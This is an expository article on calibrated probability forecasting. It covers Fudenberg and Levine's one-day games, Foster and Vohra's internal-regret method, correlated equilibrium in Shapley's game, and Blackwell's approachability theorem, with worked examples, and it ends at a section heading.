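In principle, one could find the strategy by writing out the whole game and solving it as a linear program, but the game is far too large. In Foster and Vohra's version, where a plan responds only to past weather, a forecaster with eleven possible forecasts has about $2 \times 10^{32}$ plans for a five-day game.

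Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *An Easier Way to Calibrate*, avoid the large game by applying the minimax theorem to a new, small game each day. Their manuscript dates from the same year as Hart's argument, and the journal version came out in 1999. The forecaster first makes each forecast on the grid exactly $K$ times, whatever the weather. After that, the forecaster plays a zero-sum game each day, looking only one day ahead, which is why Fudenberg and Levine call the strategies "myopic".

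The score in the one-day game is the change in a running cost, $C = \sum_d n(d)\,(\bar a(d)-d)^2$, which equals $T$ times the squared calibration error $Q_T$. If the forecaster announces $d$ today and the weather turns out to be $a$, only the group of days with forecast $d$ changes. Let $n$ be the number of earlier days in that group, $\bar a$ the frequency of rain on them, and $\bar a'$ the frequency once today is included. The one-day payoff is

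$$g(d,a) = (n+1)\,(\bar a' - d)^2 - n\,(\bar a - d)^2.$$

The forecaster wants this to be small and the adversary wants it to be large.

Take the ten-day record from the first section, in which the forecaster announced 0.25 on six days, four of them rainy, and 0.75 on four days, all dry. On day 11 the payoffs are:

| Forecast | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.467 | −0.318 |
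| 0.75 | −0.738 | +0.563 |

It has rained on more than 25% of the days forecast at 0.25 and on fewer than 75% of the days forecast at 0.75. Another rainy day would therefore worsen calibration if the forecast were 0.25 and improve it if the forecast were 0.75. A dry day would do the reverse, so either forecast is risky by itself. If the forecaster announces 0.25 with probability 0.623 and 0.75 with probability 0.377, the expected change in the loss is $+0.013$ whether it rains or not. No other mixture guarantees a smaller expected increase.

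### Why each one-day game costs so little

To bound the cost of these games in general, Fudenberg and Levine return to Hart's device and suppose that the forecaster knows today's probability of rain, $q$. For rain and dry weather, the expected payoff from announcing $d$ works out as

$$(q-d)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+1}(\bar a - q)^2.$$

The first term comes from rounding $q$ to the grid. Let $\lambda$ be the largest distance between any probability and the grid, which is $1/(2N)$ for the midpoint grid. If the forecaster announces the grid entry closest to $q$, this term is at most $\lambda^2$.

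The second term comes from luck. Even with a perfect forecast, each day's weather is either 0 or 1, so it shifts the frequency of rain in its group. The shift is largest in a small group, which is why the forecaster begins by using every forecast $K$ times. After that, $n$ is at least $K$, so the term is less than $1/(K+1)$.

The third term is never positive, so it can only help the forecaster. Its magnitude is large when the past frequency of rain in the group is far from $q$. If $d$ is close to $q$, such a group has a poor record, and one more day with a suitable probability of rain tends to move its frequency towards the forecast.

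In the example, the adversary does best by making it rain with probability 0.422. The closest forecast is 0.25, and the three terms are 0.0297, 0.0349 and −0.0512. They add up to 0.0134, which matches what the forecaster can guarantee by using the mixture, without knowing $q$.

Dropping the third term shows that a forecaster who knew $q$ could always keep the expected increase at or below

$$\frac{1}{K+1} + \lambda^2.$$

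The one-day game is finite, so by the minimax theorem the forecaster has a mixture of forecasts that achieves the same bound against both kinds of weather. Fudenberg and Levine's own formula covers any number of possible outcomes. Two of its four terms are never positive, and the other two give this bound.

The initial phase lasts $KN$ days and adds at most $KN/T$ to the expected squared error over $T$ days. That error is therefore at most $KN/T + 1/(K+1) + \lambda^2$, and the first term vanishes as $T$ grows. With $N = 10$ and $K = 399$, the initial phase takes 3,990 days, and the other two terms are 0.0025 each. The squared error is then at most 0.005 in the limit, so the ordinary calibration error $K_T$ is at most about 0.071. For two outcomes, $q(1-q)$ is at most $1/4$, so $K = 99$ and 990 initial days are enough for the same bound. Fudenberg and Levine use a law of large numbers to show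 that the bound holds with probability one, as well as on average.

They concede that their analysis "does not reveal what this strategy is", since it too relies on the minimax theorem. But each morning the forecaster now has to solve only a game with $N$ forecasts and two kinds of weather, which is an ordinary linear programming problem. The forecaster also does not need to know how many days the forecasting will last.

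Foster and Hart later found a way to omit the initial phase. They split the day's change in cost into two parts and play the one-day game for the first part only, which keeps its expected value at or below $\lambda^2$. The second part comes from luck and is at most $1/(n+1)$. For each forecast these luck terms add up to no more than $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots$, with one term for each day of use, and this sum grows only logarithmically. The expected squared error after $T$ days is then at most

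$$\lambda^2 + \frac{N(1+\ln T)}{T}.$$

With ten grid entries and 100,000 days, this is about 0.0038, so the expected value of $K_T$ is at most about 0.061. If the forecaster knows $T$ and chooses $N$ close to $T^{1/3}$, the cumulative error is of order $T^{2/3}\sqrt{\ln T}$, which is worse than Hart's bound only by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln T}$.

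## Foster and Vohra's construction: removing the regret between pairs of forecasts

In Foster and Vohra's published method, the forecaster works out from the record which forecasts would have done better in place of the ones announced, then solves a set of linear equations to get today's probabilities. Foster and Vohra (1997) sketch the proof in an appendix to *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) give a fuller version in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, following the 1998 *Biometrika* paper.

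The method treats each grid entry as an action with a loss. Announcing $d$ when the outcome is $a$ gives a loss of $(a-d)^2$, the day's contribution to the Brier score. For every ordered pair of grid entries $i$ and $j$, the forecaster calculates how much lower the total loss would have been if it had announced $j$ on every day it announced $i$, with all other forecasts unchanged. This reduction is the internal regret $R(i,j)$, and it is negative if the replacement would have increased the total loss.

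The ten-day record from the first section has two such regrets. The forecaster announced 0.25 on six days, four of them rainy, and 0.75 on four days, all dry.

| Replacement | Days affected | Actual cost | Cost after replacement | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 by 0.75 | 6 | 2.375 | 1.375 | 1 |
| 0.75 by 0.25 | 4 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2 |

### From regret to calibration

On a single day, replacing $i$ by $j$ saves

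$$(a-i)^2 - (a-j)^2 = (j-i)(2a-i-j).$$

The $a^2$ terms cancel, so the saving depends on the outcome only through a multiple of $a$. The total over all $n(i)$ days with forecast $i$ therefore depends only on the frequency of rain on those days:

$$R(i,j) = n(i)\Bigl[(\bar a(i)-i)^2 - (\bar a(i)-j)^2\Bigr].$$

For the first row of the table, this is $6 \times (0.417^2 - 0.083^2) = 1$. The regret is positive exactly when the observed frequency is closer to $j$ than to $i$. The best replacement is the grid entry closest to the observed frequency, which is at most $1/(2N)$ away on the midpoint grid with $N$ entries.

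Setting $R(i,i)=0$, adding up the forecasts and dividing by $T$ gives

$$Q_T \le \frac1T\sum_i \max_j R(i,j) + \frac{1}{4N^2}.$$

In the ten-day record, the regrets of 1 and 2 account for 0.3 of the squared calibration error of 0.329. The other 0.029 would remain even after the best replacements, because 0.75 is not exactly two thirds and 0.25 is not zero. If every regret grows more slowly than $T$, the first term tends to zero, and the squared error is in the limit at most the squared rounding error, $1/(4N^2)$. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use the grid $0, 1/N, \dots, 1$ and get the looser limit $(N+1)/N^2$, because they count the rounding error of each forecast as if the forecaster used that forecast every day. For multiples of 10%, their limit is 0.11, while weighting each forecast by its actual use gives 0.0025.

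Conversely, every well-calibrated forecaster has small internal regrets, because the squared error is never less than the regret term. The forecaster's Brier score therefore exceeds that of the best constant forecast on the grid by at most $Q_T$.

The squared loss is essential here. Suppose it rains on 70 of the 100 days with a forecast of 0.7. If the loss were the absolute distance $|a-d|$, these forecasts would have a total loss of $70\times0.3 + 30\times0.7 = 42$, whereas announcing 1 every time would have given 30. A forecaster trying to remove regret would therefore abandon a perfectly calibrated forecast of 0.7 for a forecast of 1. With squared loss, announcing 0.7 gives a total of 21, announcing 1 gives 30, and no other forecast gives a smaller total than 0.7.

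Low external regret is also not enough. This weaker property means doing about as well overall as the best single action. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give an example with three actions, A, B and C, and a standard method that favours actions with low past losses. The method has low external regret, but in the last third of the $n$ rounds it chooses B with probability at least one third, even though C's loss is one unit lower each time. The regret for not replacing B with C is about $n/9$, so it grows in proportion to $n$. Good choices in other rounds offset this mistake in the external regret, but they could not offset it in the calibration error.

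### The balance equations

To keep all the regrets small at once, the forecaster ignores the negative ones. Let $R^+(i,j)$ equal $R(i,j)$ if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The forecaster announces each grid entry $i$ with a probability $w_i$ chosen so that

$$w_i\sum_j R^+(i,j) = \sum_j w_j R^+(j,i) \qquad\text{for every } i.$$

These are the balance equations. If probability flows from each forecast to its better replacements in proportion to the regrets, then each equation sets the flow out of $i$ (the left side) equal to the flow into $i$ (the right side).

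With two forecasts there is only one condition, which for the ten-day record is $w_{0.25}\times 1 = w_{0.75}\times 2$. On day 11 the forecaster therefore announces 0.25 with probability $2/3$ and 0.75 with probability $1/3$. The forecast with the larger regret gets the smaller probability. Fudenberg and Levine's one-day game gave a similar mixture for the same record, in which 0.25 had probability 0.623.

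On day 11, 0.25 will be a worse forecast than 0.75 by 0.5 if it rains, and better by 0.5 if it stays dry. Announcing 0.25 therefore moves the first regret from 1 to 1.5 if it rains and to 0.5 if it stays dry. Announcing 0.75 moves the second regret from 2 to 1.5 if it rains and to 2.5 if it stays dry. The sum of the squared regrets is now $1^2+2^2=5$, and it changes as follows.

| Forecast | Probability | Sum of squares if it rains | Sum of squares if dry |
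|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2/3 | 6.25 | 4.25 |
| 0.75 | 1/3 | 3.25 | 7.25 |
| Expected value | | **5.25** | **5.25** |

The expected increase is 0.25 whichever weather the adversary chooses. If the forecaster continues in this way, the expected sum of squares grows by at most 0.25 a day and is at most about 2,503 after day 10,000. Each regret then has an expected value of at most about 50, or 0.005 per day, compared with 0.1 and 0.2 per day after the first ten days.

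### Why the regrets stay small

The same calculation works for any grid. Let $\ell_i = (a-i)^2$ be the cost of forecast $i$ under today's outcome. If the forecaster announces $i$, each regret $R(i,j)$ changes by $\ell_i-\ell_j$, and the square of its positive part grows by at most

$$2R^+(i,j)(\ell_i-\ell_j) + (\ell_i-\ell_j)^2.$$

The first part could be large, because it is proportional to the regret already accumulated. But its expected value, added up over all pairs, is

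$$2\sum_{i,j} w_i R^+(i,j)(\ell_i-\ell_j) = 2\sum_i \ell_i\Bigl(w_i\sum_j R^+(i,j) - \sum_j w_jR^+(j,i)\Bigr).$$

The right-hand side comes from collecting the terms that contain the same cost $\ell_i$. Each bracket is the flow out of $i$ minus the flow into $i$, which is zero by the balance equations. The adversary's choice of weather affects only the costs $\ell_i$, and each cost has a coefficient of zero.

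Only the second part remains. Announcing $i$ changes $N-1$ regrets, each by at most 1, so the expected sum of squares is at most $(N-1)T$ after $T$ days. The expected value of each regret is therefore at most $\sqrt{(N-1)T}$, which grows more slowly than $T$.

Foster and Vohra obtain the bound $\sqrt{2NT}$ for $N$ forecasts by crediting each day to all the forecasts in proportion to their probabilities, instead of only to the forecast drawn. Over a long run the two ways of counting give the same average regrets, because the forecaster uses each forecast about as often as its probabilities imply.

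Calibration depends on the largest regret out of each forecast, added up over the grid. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected total is less than $N\sqrt T$, so

$$\mathbb E[Q_T] \le \frac{N}{\sqrt T} + \frac{1}{4N^2}.$$

For $N=10$, the first term takes 16 million days to fall to 0.0025, the size of the second. Foster and Hart's version of the one-day game guarantees a total of about 0.0038 after only 100,000 days. The regret proof therefore gives a slower guarantee, though the forecaster may do much better in practice than the bound implies. Mannor and Stoltz (2009), in *A Geometric Proof of Calibration*, also find that this approach gives a worse rate than applying Blackwell's theorem directly.

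### Why the equations always have a solution

Foster and Vohra use the duality theorem of linear programming to show that suitable probabilities exist, and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use the Perron–Frobenius theorem on matrices with nonnegative entries. An elementary argument uses a random walk, in which a token moves around the grid of forecasts. From $i$ it moves to $j$ with probability $R^+(i,j)/\mu$, where $\mu$ is a number at least as large as the total positive regret out of any forecast, and otherwise it stays at $i$.

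Suppose the token's starting position is random, with probabilities $w$ that are unchanged after one step. Then the token is as likely to leave each grid entry as to arrive there, which is the balance equation divided by $\mu$. To show that such a $w$ exists, we can start the token anywhere and average the probabilities of its position over the first $m$ steps. Moving every term of the average one step ahead removes the first term and adds a new one at the end, so the averaged probabilities change by at most $2/m$ in total. As $m$ grows, some subsequence of these averages converges, and its limit is such a $w$ because one more step leaves it unchanged. In practice, the forecaster solves the equations by Gaussian elimination.

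If some forecast has no positive regret, the forecaster can announce it with certainty, because no probability flows out of it and none flows in from the other forecasts, which have probability zero. This applies to every forecast that the forecaster has not yet used, so the forecasts on the first $N$ days need not be random. The adversary can foresee these forecasts and choose outcomes that make each of them inaccurate, but each such day adds only a bounded amount to the regrets. The forecaster has to randomise only when every forecast on the grid has a better replacement.

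### The earlier algorithm

*A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives a rule that randomises only between neighbouring forecasts. Foster recalls there that his and Vohra's first algorithm, from 1991, was almost identical to this rule, but that its proof was "very long". The regret method came later and has a much shorter proof. It may be nearly as old, since the 1997 appendix refers readers to the 1991 manuscript for the details.

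### Calibrated players and correlated equilibrium

In a repeated game, a player can use this method to forecast an opponent's moves. Each forecast gives a probability for every possible move, and the loss is the squared distance between the forecast and the actual outcome. Foster and Vohra asked what happens if both players make calibrated forecasts of each other and always choose a best reply to their current forecast.

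They illustrate the answer with a game invented by Lloyd Shapley in 1964. Two players each choose 1, 2 or 3. The first player wins a point if the numbers match, and the second wins a point if their number is one higher than the first player's, where 1 counts as one higher than 3. Otherwise nobody scores.

| | Second player picks 1 | Second player picks 2 | Second player picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
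| First player picks 1 | first scores | second scores | nobody scores |
| First player picks 2 | nobody scores | first scores | second scores |
| First player picks 3 | second scores | nobody scores | first scores |

In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently and neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. The only Nash equilibrium of this game is for both players to pick each number with probability 1/3, which earns each an average of 1/3 of a point.

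Now suppose an umpire draws one of the six scoring pairs with equal probability and privately tells each player their own number. If the first player hears "1", the second player heard 1 or 2 with equal probability. Playing 1 or 2 therefore wins half the time, and playing 3 never wins. The first player cannot gain by disobeying, and the same is true for every other instruction to either player. A distribution over pairs of moves with this property is called a correlated equilibrium. Here each player scores half a point on average, because someone scores in every pair the umpire draws.

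Foster and Vohra proved that calibrated players approach the set of correlated equilibria without an umpire. The rounds in which the first player chose some move $x$ can be grouped by forecast. In each group, $x$ was a best reply to the forecast, and because the forecasts are calibrated, the opponent's actual moves matched the forecast in the long run. A move that is a best reply to each of several mixtures of moves is also a best reply to any average of them, so $x$ is a best reply to the opponent's overall behaviour in the rounds when the first player chose it. This is the umpire's condition, with the player's own choice of $x$ in place of the instruction.

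The proof needs each player to always break ties between best replies the same way. In matching pennies, both players could forecast heads with probability 0.5 every round, which makes heads and tails equally good replies. If both choose heads on even rounds and tails on odd ones, both are calibrated. But the coins always match, and the losing player would gain by switching.

Calibration also does not determine which correlated equilibrium the players reach. Foster and Vohra show that, for almost every game, suitable calibrated forecasts can lead to any of its correlated equilibria, so calibration alone cannot guarantee a Nash equilibrium. Players who use cruder forecasts may not reach even a correlated equilibrium. In "fictitious play", each player forecasts the opponent's next move from the overall frequencies of the opponent's past moves. In Shapley's game, players who forecast this way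 cycle through the six scoring pairs, staying longer at each one every time, and never come close to a correlated equilibrium. By the theorem, at least one of them must be poorly calibrated.

Three years later, Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) dispensed with the forecasts in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*. Each player tracks the regrets between pairs of their own moves. Hart and Mas-Colell show that play converges to the set of correlated equilibria if and only if all players' average regrets vanish. A player who chooses moves using the balance equations makes their own average regrets vanish, however the others play.

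Their main procedure, "regret-matching", avoids solving the equations. The player moves like the token in the random walk. From the previous move, the player switches to each better one with a probability proportional to the average regret. If all players do this, play converges to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. The common history of play can coordinate their moves as the umpire did.

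This shortcut does not protect a player against an adversary who knows the procedure. Suppose the forecaster with the ten-day record used regret-matching, announced 0.75 on the last day, and divided the average regrets by $\mu = 1$. The average regret for not switching to 0.25 is 0.2, so the forecaster would announce 0.75 again with probability 0.8, instead of the $1/3$ given by the balance equations. An adversary who saw yesterday's forecast could exploit this by keeping today dry. Hart and Mas-Colell therefore recommend the balance equations against sophisticated opponents. To prove that these equations remove every regret, they treat the list of regrets as a vector payoff and apply Blackwell's approachability theorem.

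## Blackwell's approachability theorem

The forecaster in the last section has to keep all the regrets small at once, one for each pair of forecasts. Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, studied repeated games of this kind in general. In each round a player and an opponent choose actions, which together determine a vector payoff, such as a point in the plane. The player cannot simply maximise this payoff, because (3, 1) is neither more nor less than (1, 3). Blackwell therefore fixed a target set $S$ and asked whether the player can force the average payoff towards it, whatever the opponent does.

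The set $S$ is approachable if the player has a strategy such that, for every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a number of rounds after which the average stays within $\varepsilon$ of $S$ forever, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. That number must be the same for all opponents. The set is excludable if the opponent can, in the same sense, keep the average at least some fixed distance from $S$.

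With one-dimensional payoffs, this reduces to the minimax theorem. Let $v$ be the value of the game and let the target be $[c, \infty)$. If $c \le v$, the player approaches the target by playing an optimal mixed strategy every round. If $c > v$, the opponent's optimal strategy holds the long-run average at or below $v$, which excludes the target. Conversely, suppose the two sides of the minimax theorem differed, and take a $c$ strictly between them. An opponent who knew the player's method could keep the average below $c$, and a player who knew the opponent's method could keep it above $c$, so the target would be neither approachable nor excludable.

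In one dimension, then, the player can use the same mixed strategy every time, but this may not be possible in two dimensions. Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, give a game in which the player and the opponent name numbers $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, and the payoff is the point $(x,y)$. The target is the diagonal, where $x=y$. A player who knew $y$ could hit the diagonal by naming the same number, but no fixed $x$ works against every $y$. In the repeated game, the player can copy the opponent's previous number. The running totals then never differ by more than 1, so after $T$ rounds the averages differ by at most $1/T$.

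Copying requires the player to see what the opponent did. In *Infinitely Repeatable Games*, a paper from a doctoral thesis that Blackwell supervised, Katz analysed the case where the player learns nothing about the opponent's moves. A closed set is then approachable only if a single mixed strategy, used in every round, keeps the expected payoff inside the set whatever the opponent does. To approach any other approachable set, the player needs information about the opponent's past moves.

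### The projection condition

Suppose that the average payoff after $T$ rounds is $\bar g_T$, which lies outside the target, and let $\pi_T$ be the nearest point of the target. Draw the line through $\pi_T$ at right angles to the segment from $\pi_T$ to $\bar g_T$. (In three dimensions this is a plane, and in more dimensions a hyperplane.) Blackwell's condition is that the player has a mixed strategy $p$ whose expected payoff falls on this line or on the far side of it from $\bar g_T$, whichever action $b$ the opponent takes:

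$$\bigl(g(p,b)-\pi_T\bigr)\cdot\bigl(\bar g_T-\pi_T\bigr)\le 0 \qquad\text{for every } b.$$

If every point outside the target has such a $p$, the target is approachable. The player uses the $p$ for the current average when that average is outside the target, and any action otherwise.

The condition allows the expected payoff to lie outside the target, even far from it, as long as it is not on the same side of the line as the current average. The player has to choose $p$ before seeing $b$, so one $p$ must work against all of the opponent's actions. But the player may choose a different $p$ in the next round, when the average and the line have changed.

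### Why the average converges

Let $\delta_T$ be the distance from the average to the target, and let $g$ be the payoff in round $T+1$. The new average is $(T\bar g_T + g)/(T+1)$. Its distance from the target is at most its distance from the old nearest point $\pi_T$, which still belongs to the target. Multiplying by $T+1$ and squaring gives

$$(T+1)^2\delta_{T+1}^2 \le T^2\delta_T^2 + |g-\pi_T|^2 + 2T\,(g-\pi_T)\cdot(\bar g_T-\pi_T).$$

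The last term is the dangerous one, because it has the factor $T$. By the projection condition its expected value is at most zero. The middle term is at most some constant $\kappa$, the largest possible squared distance between a payoff and a nearest point. The expected value of $T^2\delta_T^2$ therefore grows by at most $\kappa$ per round and is at most $\kappa T$ after $T$ rounds. Dividing by $T^2$ gives $\mathbb E[\delta_T^2]\le\kappa/T$, and so

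$$\mathbb E[\delta_T]\le\sqrt{\kappa/T}.$$

This bound depends on the number of dimensions only through $\kappa$. If payoffs with a thousand coordinates are no further from the target than those in a two-dimensional game, the guarantee is the same.

Perchet (2013), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences*, also shows that the probability that the distance reaches $\eta$ in round $T$ or later is at most $2\kappa/(\eta^2T)$. For convex targets, Perchet obtains a bound that falls exponentially in $T$.

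The last section's proof that the regrets stay small is a special case of this proof. The target there is the set of all lists with no positive entry. Foster notes that replacing each positive entry with zero gives the nearest point in this kind of target, so the difference between the average and its nearest point is the list of the average's positive parts. The sum of the squared positive regrets is $T^2\delta_T^2$, and the balance equations make the expected value of the dangerous term exactly zero.

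### Matching pennies without regret

Suppose the player wins a round of matching pennies if the two coins match. Let the first coordinate of the payoff be 1 if the opponent shows heads, and the second be 1 if the player wins.

| | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player shows heads | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Player shows tails | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The average payoff is then a point $(h,m)$, where $h$ is the share of heads and $m$ the share of matches. Always showing heads would have matched in a share $h$ of the rounds, and always showing tails in a share $1-h$. The player has no regret over either choice if $m\ge\max(h,1-h)$. In the unit square, this target is a triangle with corners (0, 1), (1, 1) and (½, ½). According to *Blackwell prediction for categorical data* (2011), Blackwell used the same picture to predict an arbitrary sequence of zeros and ones.

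No single mixed strategy keeps the expected payoff in the triangle against both heads and tails. Suppose the player shows heads with probability $p$. Against heads, the expected payoff is $(1,p)$, which is in the triangle only if $p=1$. Against tails, it is $(0,1-p)$, which is in the triangle only if $p=0$.

The projection condition nevertheless holds everywhere. The area below the triangle has three parts:

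| Position of the average | Nearest point of the target | What the player shows |
|---|---|---|
| To the left: $h\le m<1-h$ | on the left edge | tails |
| To the right: $1-h\le m<h$ | on the right edge | heads |
| Below: $m$ smaller than both $h$ and $1-h$ | the corner (½, ½) | heads with probability $p$ |

In the left-hand part, showing tails gives a payoff vector of (0, 1) or (1, 0). Both lie on the line through the left edge, as the condition requires. The right-hand part is its mirror image.

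In the lower part the player has to randomise. The two possible expected payoffs, $(1,p)$ and $(0,1-p)$, are the ends of a segment through the corner, and $p$ determines its slope. The player turns the segment until it is at right angles to the direction of the average, which gives

$$p=\frac12+\frac{h-\frac12}{1-2m}.$$

Suppose that after ten rounds the opponent has shown heads six times and the player has matched three times. The average is (0.6, 0.3), its squared distance from the corner is 0.05, and $p=0.75$. Round 11 has four possible outcomes.

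| Opponent | Coins match? | Probability | New average | Squared distance from the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | yes | 0.75 | (0.636, 0.364) | 0.037 |
| heads | no | 0.25 | (0.636, 0.273) | 0.070 |
| tails | yes | 0.25 | (0.545, 0.364) | 0.021 |
| tails | no | 0.75 | (0.545, 0.273) | 0.054 |

The opponent's choice of coin can affect which way the average moves, but the expected squared distance falls to about 0.045 regardless.

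Two points in the unit square are at most $\sqrt2$ apart, so $\kappa=2$ is large enough here, and the expected distance after $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{2/T}$. The shortfall in matches, $\max(h,1-h)-m$, is at most $\sqrt2$ times the distance, so its expected value is at most $2/\sqrt T$. Over 10,000 rounds, the player can expect to fall at most 200 matches behind the better of the two constant choices. If the opponent shows heads 70% of the time, the player can expect to match in at least about 68% of rounds, compared with 50% under the minimax strategy of showing heads and tails with equal probability.

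### Convex targets: a reply to each strategy

Checking the projection condition at every point outside the target can be tedious. For closed convex sets, Blackwell gave a second condition that is often much easier to check. A set is convex if it contains the segment between any two of its points. A closed convex set is approachable exactly when, for every mixed strategy $q$ of the opponent, the player has a reply $p$ with $g(p,q)$ in the set.

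In matching pennies, if the player knows that the opponent shows heads with probability $q$, the player shows the more likely side and gets the expected payoff $(q,\max(q,1-q))$, which is in the triangle.

The reply condition seems to give the player an unfair advantage, since in the real game nobody announces $q$. The proof removes this advantage with the minimax theorem. Take a point $z$ outside the set and its nearest point $\pi$. Because the set is convex, all of it lies on the far side of the line through $\pi$ (or on the line itself). Now let the player and opponent play an ordinary zero-sum game for the number

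$$\bigl(g(p,q)-\pi\bigr)\cdot(z-\pi),$$

which the player wants to make small. Against any known $q$, the player has a reply with $g(p,q)$ in the set, and this makes the number zero or less. By the minimax theorem, the player has one $p$ that makes it zero or less against every $q$. That is the projection condition at $z$.

Fixing a direction turns the vector payoff into a single number, which lets the player replace a separate reply to each opponent strategy with one strategy that works against all of them. This replacement fails for the vector payoff itself, as the diagonal game showed. The player therefore requires only that each expected payoff lie on the set's side of one line at a time, not in the set itself.

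If the reply condition fails, the opponent has a strategy $q_0$ against which no reply gives an expected payoff in the target set. The expected payoffs available to the player against $q_0$ form a closed convex set at a positive distance from the target. If the opponent plays $q_0$ in every round, the average payoff converges to this set by the law of large numbers, so the target is excludable. Every closed convex set is therefore either approachable or excludable, like every half-line in the one-dimensional game.

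Perchet cites a proof by Shie Mannor and John Tsitsiklis that deciding whether a convex set is approachable is NP-hard in general, even if the set is a single point. However, the player does not need to know in advance whether the set is approachable, or how close the average payoff can get to it. Suppose that against the worst $q$, the player's best reply leaves the expected payoff at distance $\delta$ from the set. If the player minimises the worst case of the zero-sum game above in every round, the average payoff ends up within $\delta$ of the set.

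### Sets that are not convex

Any closed set that meets the projection condition is approachable. For example, the matching-pennies player can approach just the two lower edges of the triangle, although they form a bent line. If the average is above the bend, the player shows heads when $h$ is at least ½ and tails otherwise, which keeps the expected payoffs on the line through the nearer edge. The condition is also nearly necessary. As Perchet explains, Xavier Spinat proved that a closed set is approachable if and only if it contains a set that meets the projection condition.

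The reply condition, by contrast, is no longer sufficient. Suppose that in each round the player either rests, for a payoff of (0, 0), or works, in which case the opponent chooses between (1, 0) and (1, 1). The first average is the share of rounds in which the player worked, and the second is the share in which the player received a bonus. The target has two separate pieces:

- the player worked in exactly half of the rounds and received a bonus in at most a quarter of all rounds;
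- the player worked in every round and received a bonus in at least a quarter.

If the opponent grants bonuses with a known probability $q$, the player has a good reply, which is to work always if $q\ge\frac14$ and half the time otherwise. But the opponent can prevent the average from settling by granting every bonus while the average is near the first piece, which raises the share of bonuses towards a half, and none while it is near the second, which lowers the share towards zero. The player then has to keep moving the average from one piece to the other. Since a single round late in the game hardly changes the average, it passes through the gap between the pieces each time, so the target is not approachable.

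The set is not excludable either. A player who knows that the game will last $2n$ rounds can work for the first $n$, then rest if at most half of those rounds brought a bonus and keep working if more did. Either way, the average is in the target at the end. The player can keep returning close to the target by repeating this plan over longer and longer stretches. *Weak Approachability* deals with such cases by letting the strategy depend on the length of the game. Under that weaker definition, every set is either approachable or excludable.

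### Equivalence with no-regret learning

The method for deriving a no-regret strategy from Blackwell's theorem in matching pennies also works with any finite number of actions. In the lecture notes *B.A.T Review and Calibrated Forecasting*, Abernethy uses a payoff vector with one coordinate for each action, equal to the player's loss minus the loss of that action. The target is the set of vectors with no positive coordinate. If the player knew the losses, choosing the action with the smallest loss would put the payoff in the target, so the reply condition holds.

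Abernethy and colleagues proved that, conversely, one can build an approachability strategy from any no-regret method. The methods they consider solve online linear optimisation. In each round, a learner picks a point $\theta_t$ from a bounded convex set, then sees a vector $g_t$ and gains $\theta_t\cdot g_t$. The regret is how much more the best fixed $\theta$ would have gained in total. Standard methods, such as gradient descent, keep the regret to the order of $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds.

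The conversion is easiest to see when the target is a convex cone, a convex set that also contains every positive multiple of each of its points. Let the learner choose among vectors $\theta$ of length at most 1 that point away from the cone, meaning that $\theta\cdot s\le0$ for every $s$ in it. The distance from any point $z$ to the cone is then the largest value of $\theta\cdot z$. Each round has three steps:

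1. The learner proposes a direction $\theta_t$.
2. The player finds a mixed strategy whose expected payoff satisfies $\theta_t\cdot g\le0$ whatever the opponent does. The reply condition and the minimax theorem ensure that there is one.
3. The opponent acts, and the player passes the resulting expected payoff $g_t$ to the learner.

The player's choice in step 2 prevents the learner from ever making a positive gain. But a learner with low regret gains almost as much as the best fixed direction, so no fixed direction can have gained much either. Writing $\bar g_T$ for the average of the $g_t$,

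$$\operatorname{dist}(\bar g_T,S)=\max_\theta\,\theta\cdot\bar g_T=\frac1T\sum_t\theta_t\cdot g_t+\frac{\text{Regret}_T}{T}\le\frac{\text{Regret}_T}{T}.$$

The actual payoffs differ from the expected ones only by chance, and these differences average out. For a bounded convex target $S$ that is not a cone, Abernethy and colleagues add a coordinate equal to 1 to every payoff and every point of the target, then use the cone that the new target generates. This multiplies the bound by at most $1+\|S\|$, where $\|S\|$ is the greatest distance from the origin to a point of $S$.

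Blackwell's own strategy corresponds to a learner who always proposes the best direction so far, which runs from the target's nearest point to the current average. A different learner gives a different approachability strategy, which may not require the player to compute the nearest point. The equivalence is useful mainly because it makes many learning algorithms available for approachability problems.

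Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2024) show in *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* that converting an approachability problem into a regret problem can make the optimal rate of convergence far slower. In some cases the player can keep the distance to the target set at zero, but cannot immediately bring the regret to zero in the converted problem. A bound on the regret still gives a bound on the distance, but even the best regret bound may greatly overstate the distance.

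### Blackwell's work in the 1950s

Blackwell knew that his theorem applied to regret. James Hannan constructed the first strategy whose average regret vanishes against every opponent. Abernethy and colleagues note that Blackwell derived essentially the same guarantee from approachability. Perchet also finds the idea at the end of Hannan's paper and in the textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

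Blackwell's argument appears in a three-page paper, "Controlled random walks". The bibliography at Celebratio Mathematica lists it in the proceedings, published in 1956, of the International Congress of Mathematicians held in Amsterdam from 2 to 9 September 1954. The *Pacific Journal of Mathematics* received the full approachability paper on 14 September 1954 and published it in March 1956.

Fudenberg and Levine described calibration in the abstract of their 1999 proof as a refinement of "an idea first introduced by David Blackwell in 1955". The date matches neither the congress nor the printed papers. The idea is probably playing without regret, because the only work by Blackwell in the reference list of their 1996 draft is "Controlled random walks". In a footnote to the draft, they describe a version of calibration for actions instead of forecasts, which amounts to low internal regret.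 This refines Hannan's guarantee, which concerns only external regret. They add that Hart and Mas-Colell's analysis shows how closely calibration and approachability are connected.

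## Calibration as an approachability problem

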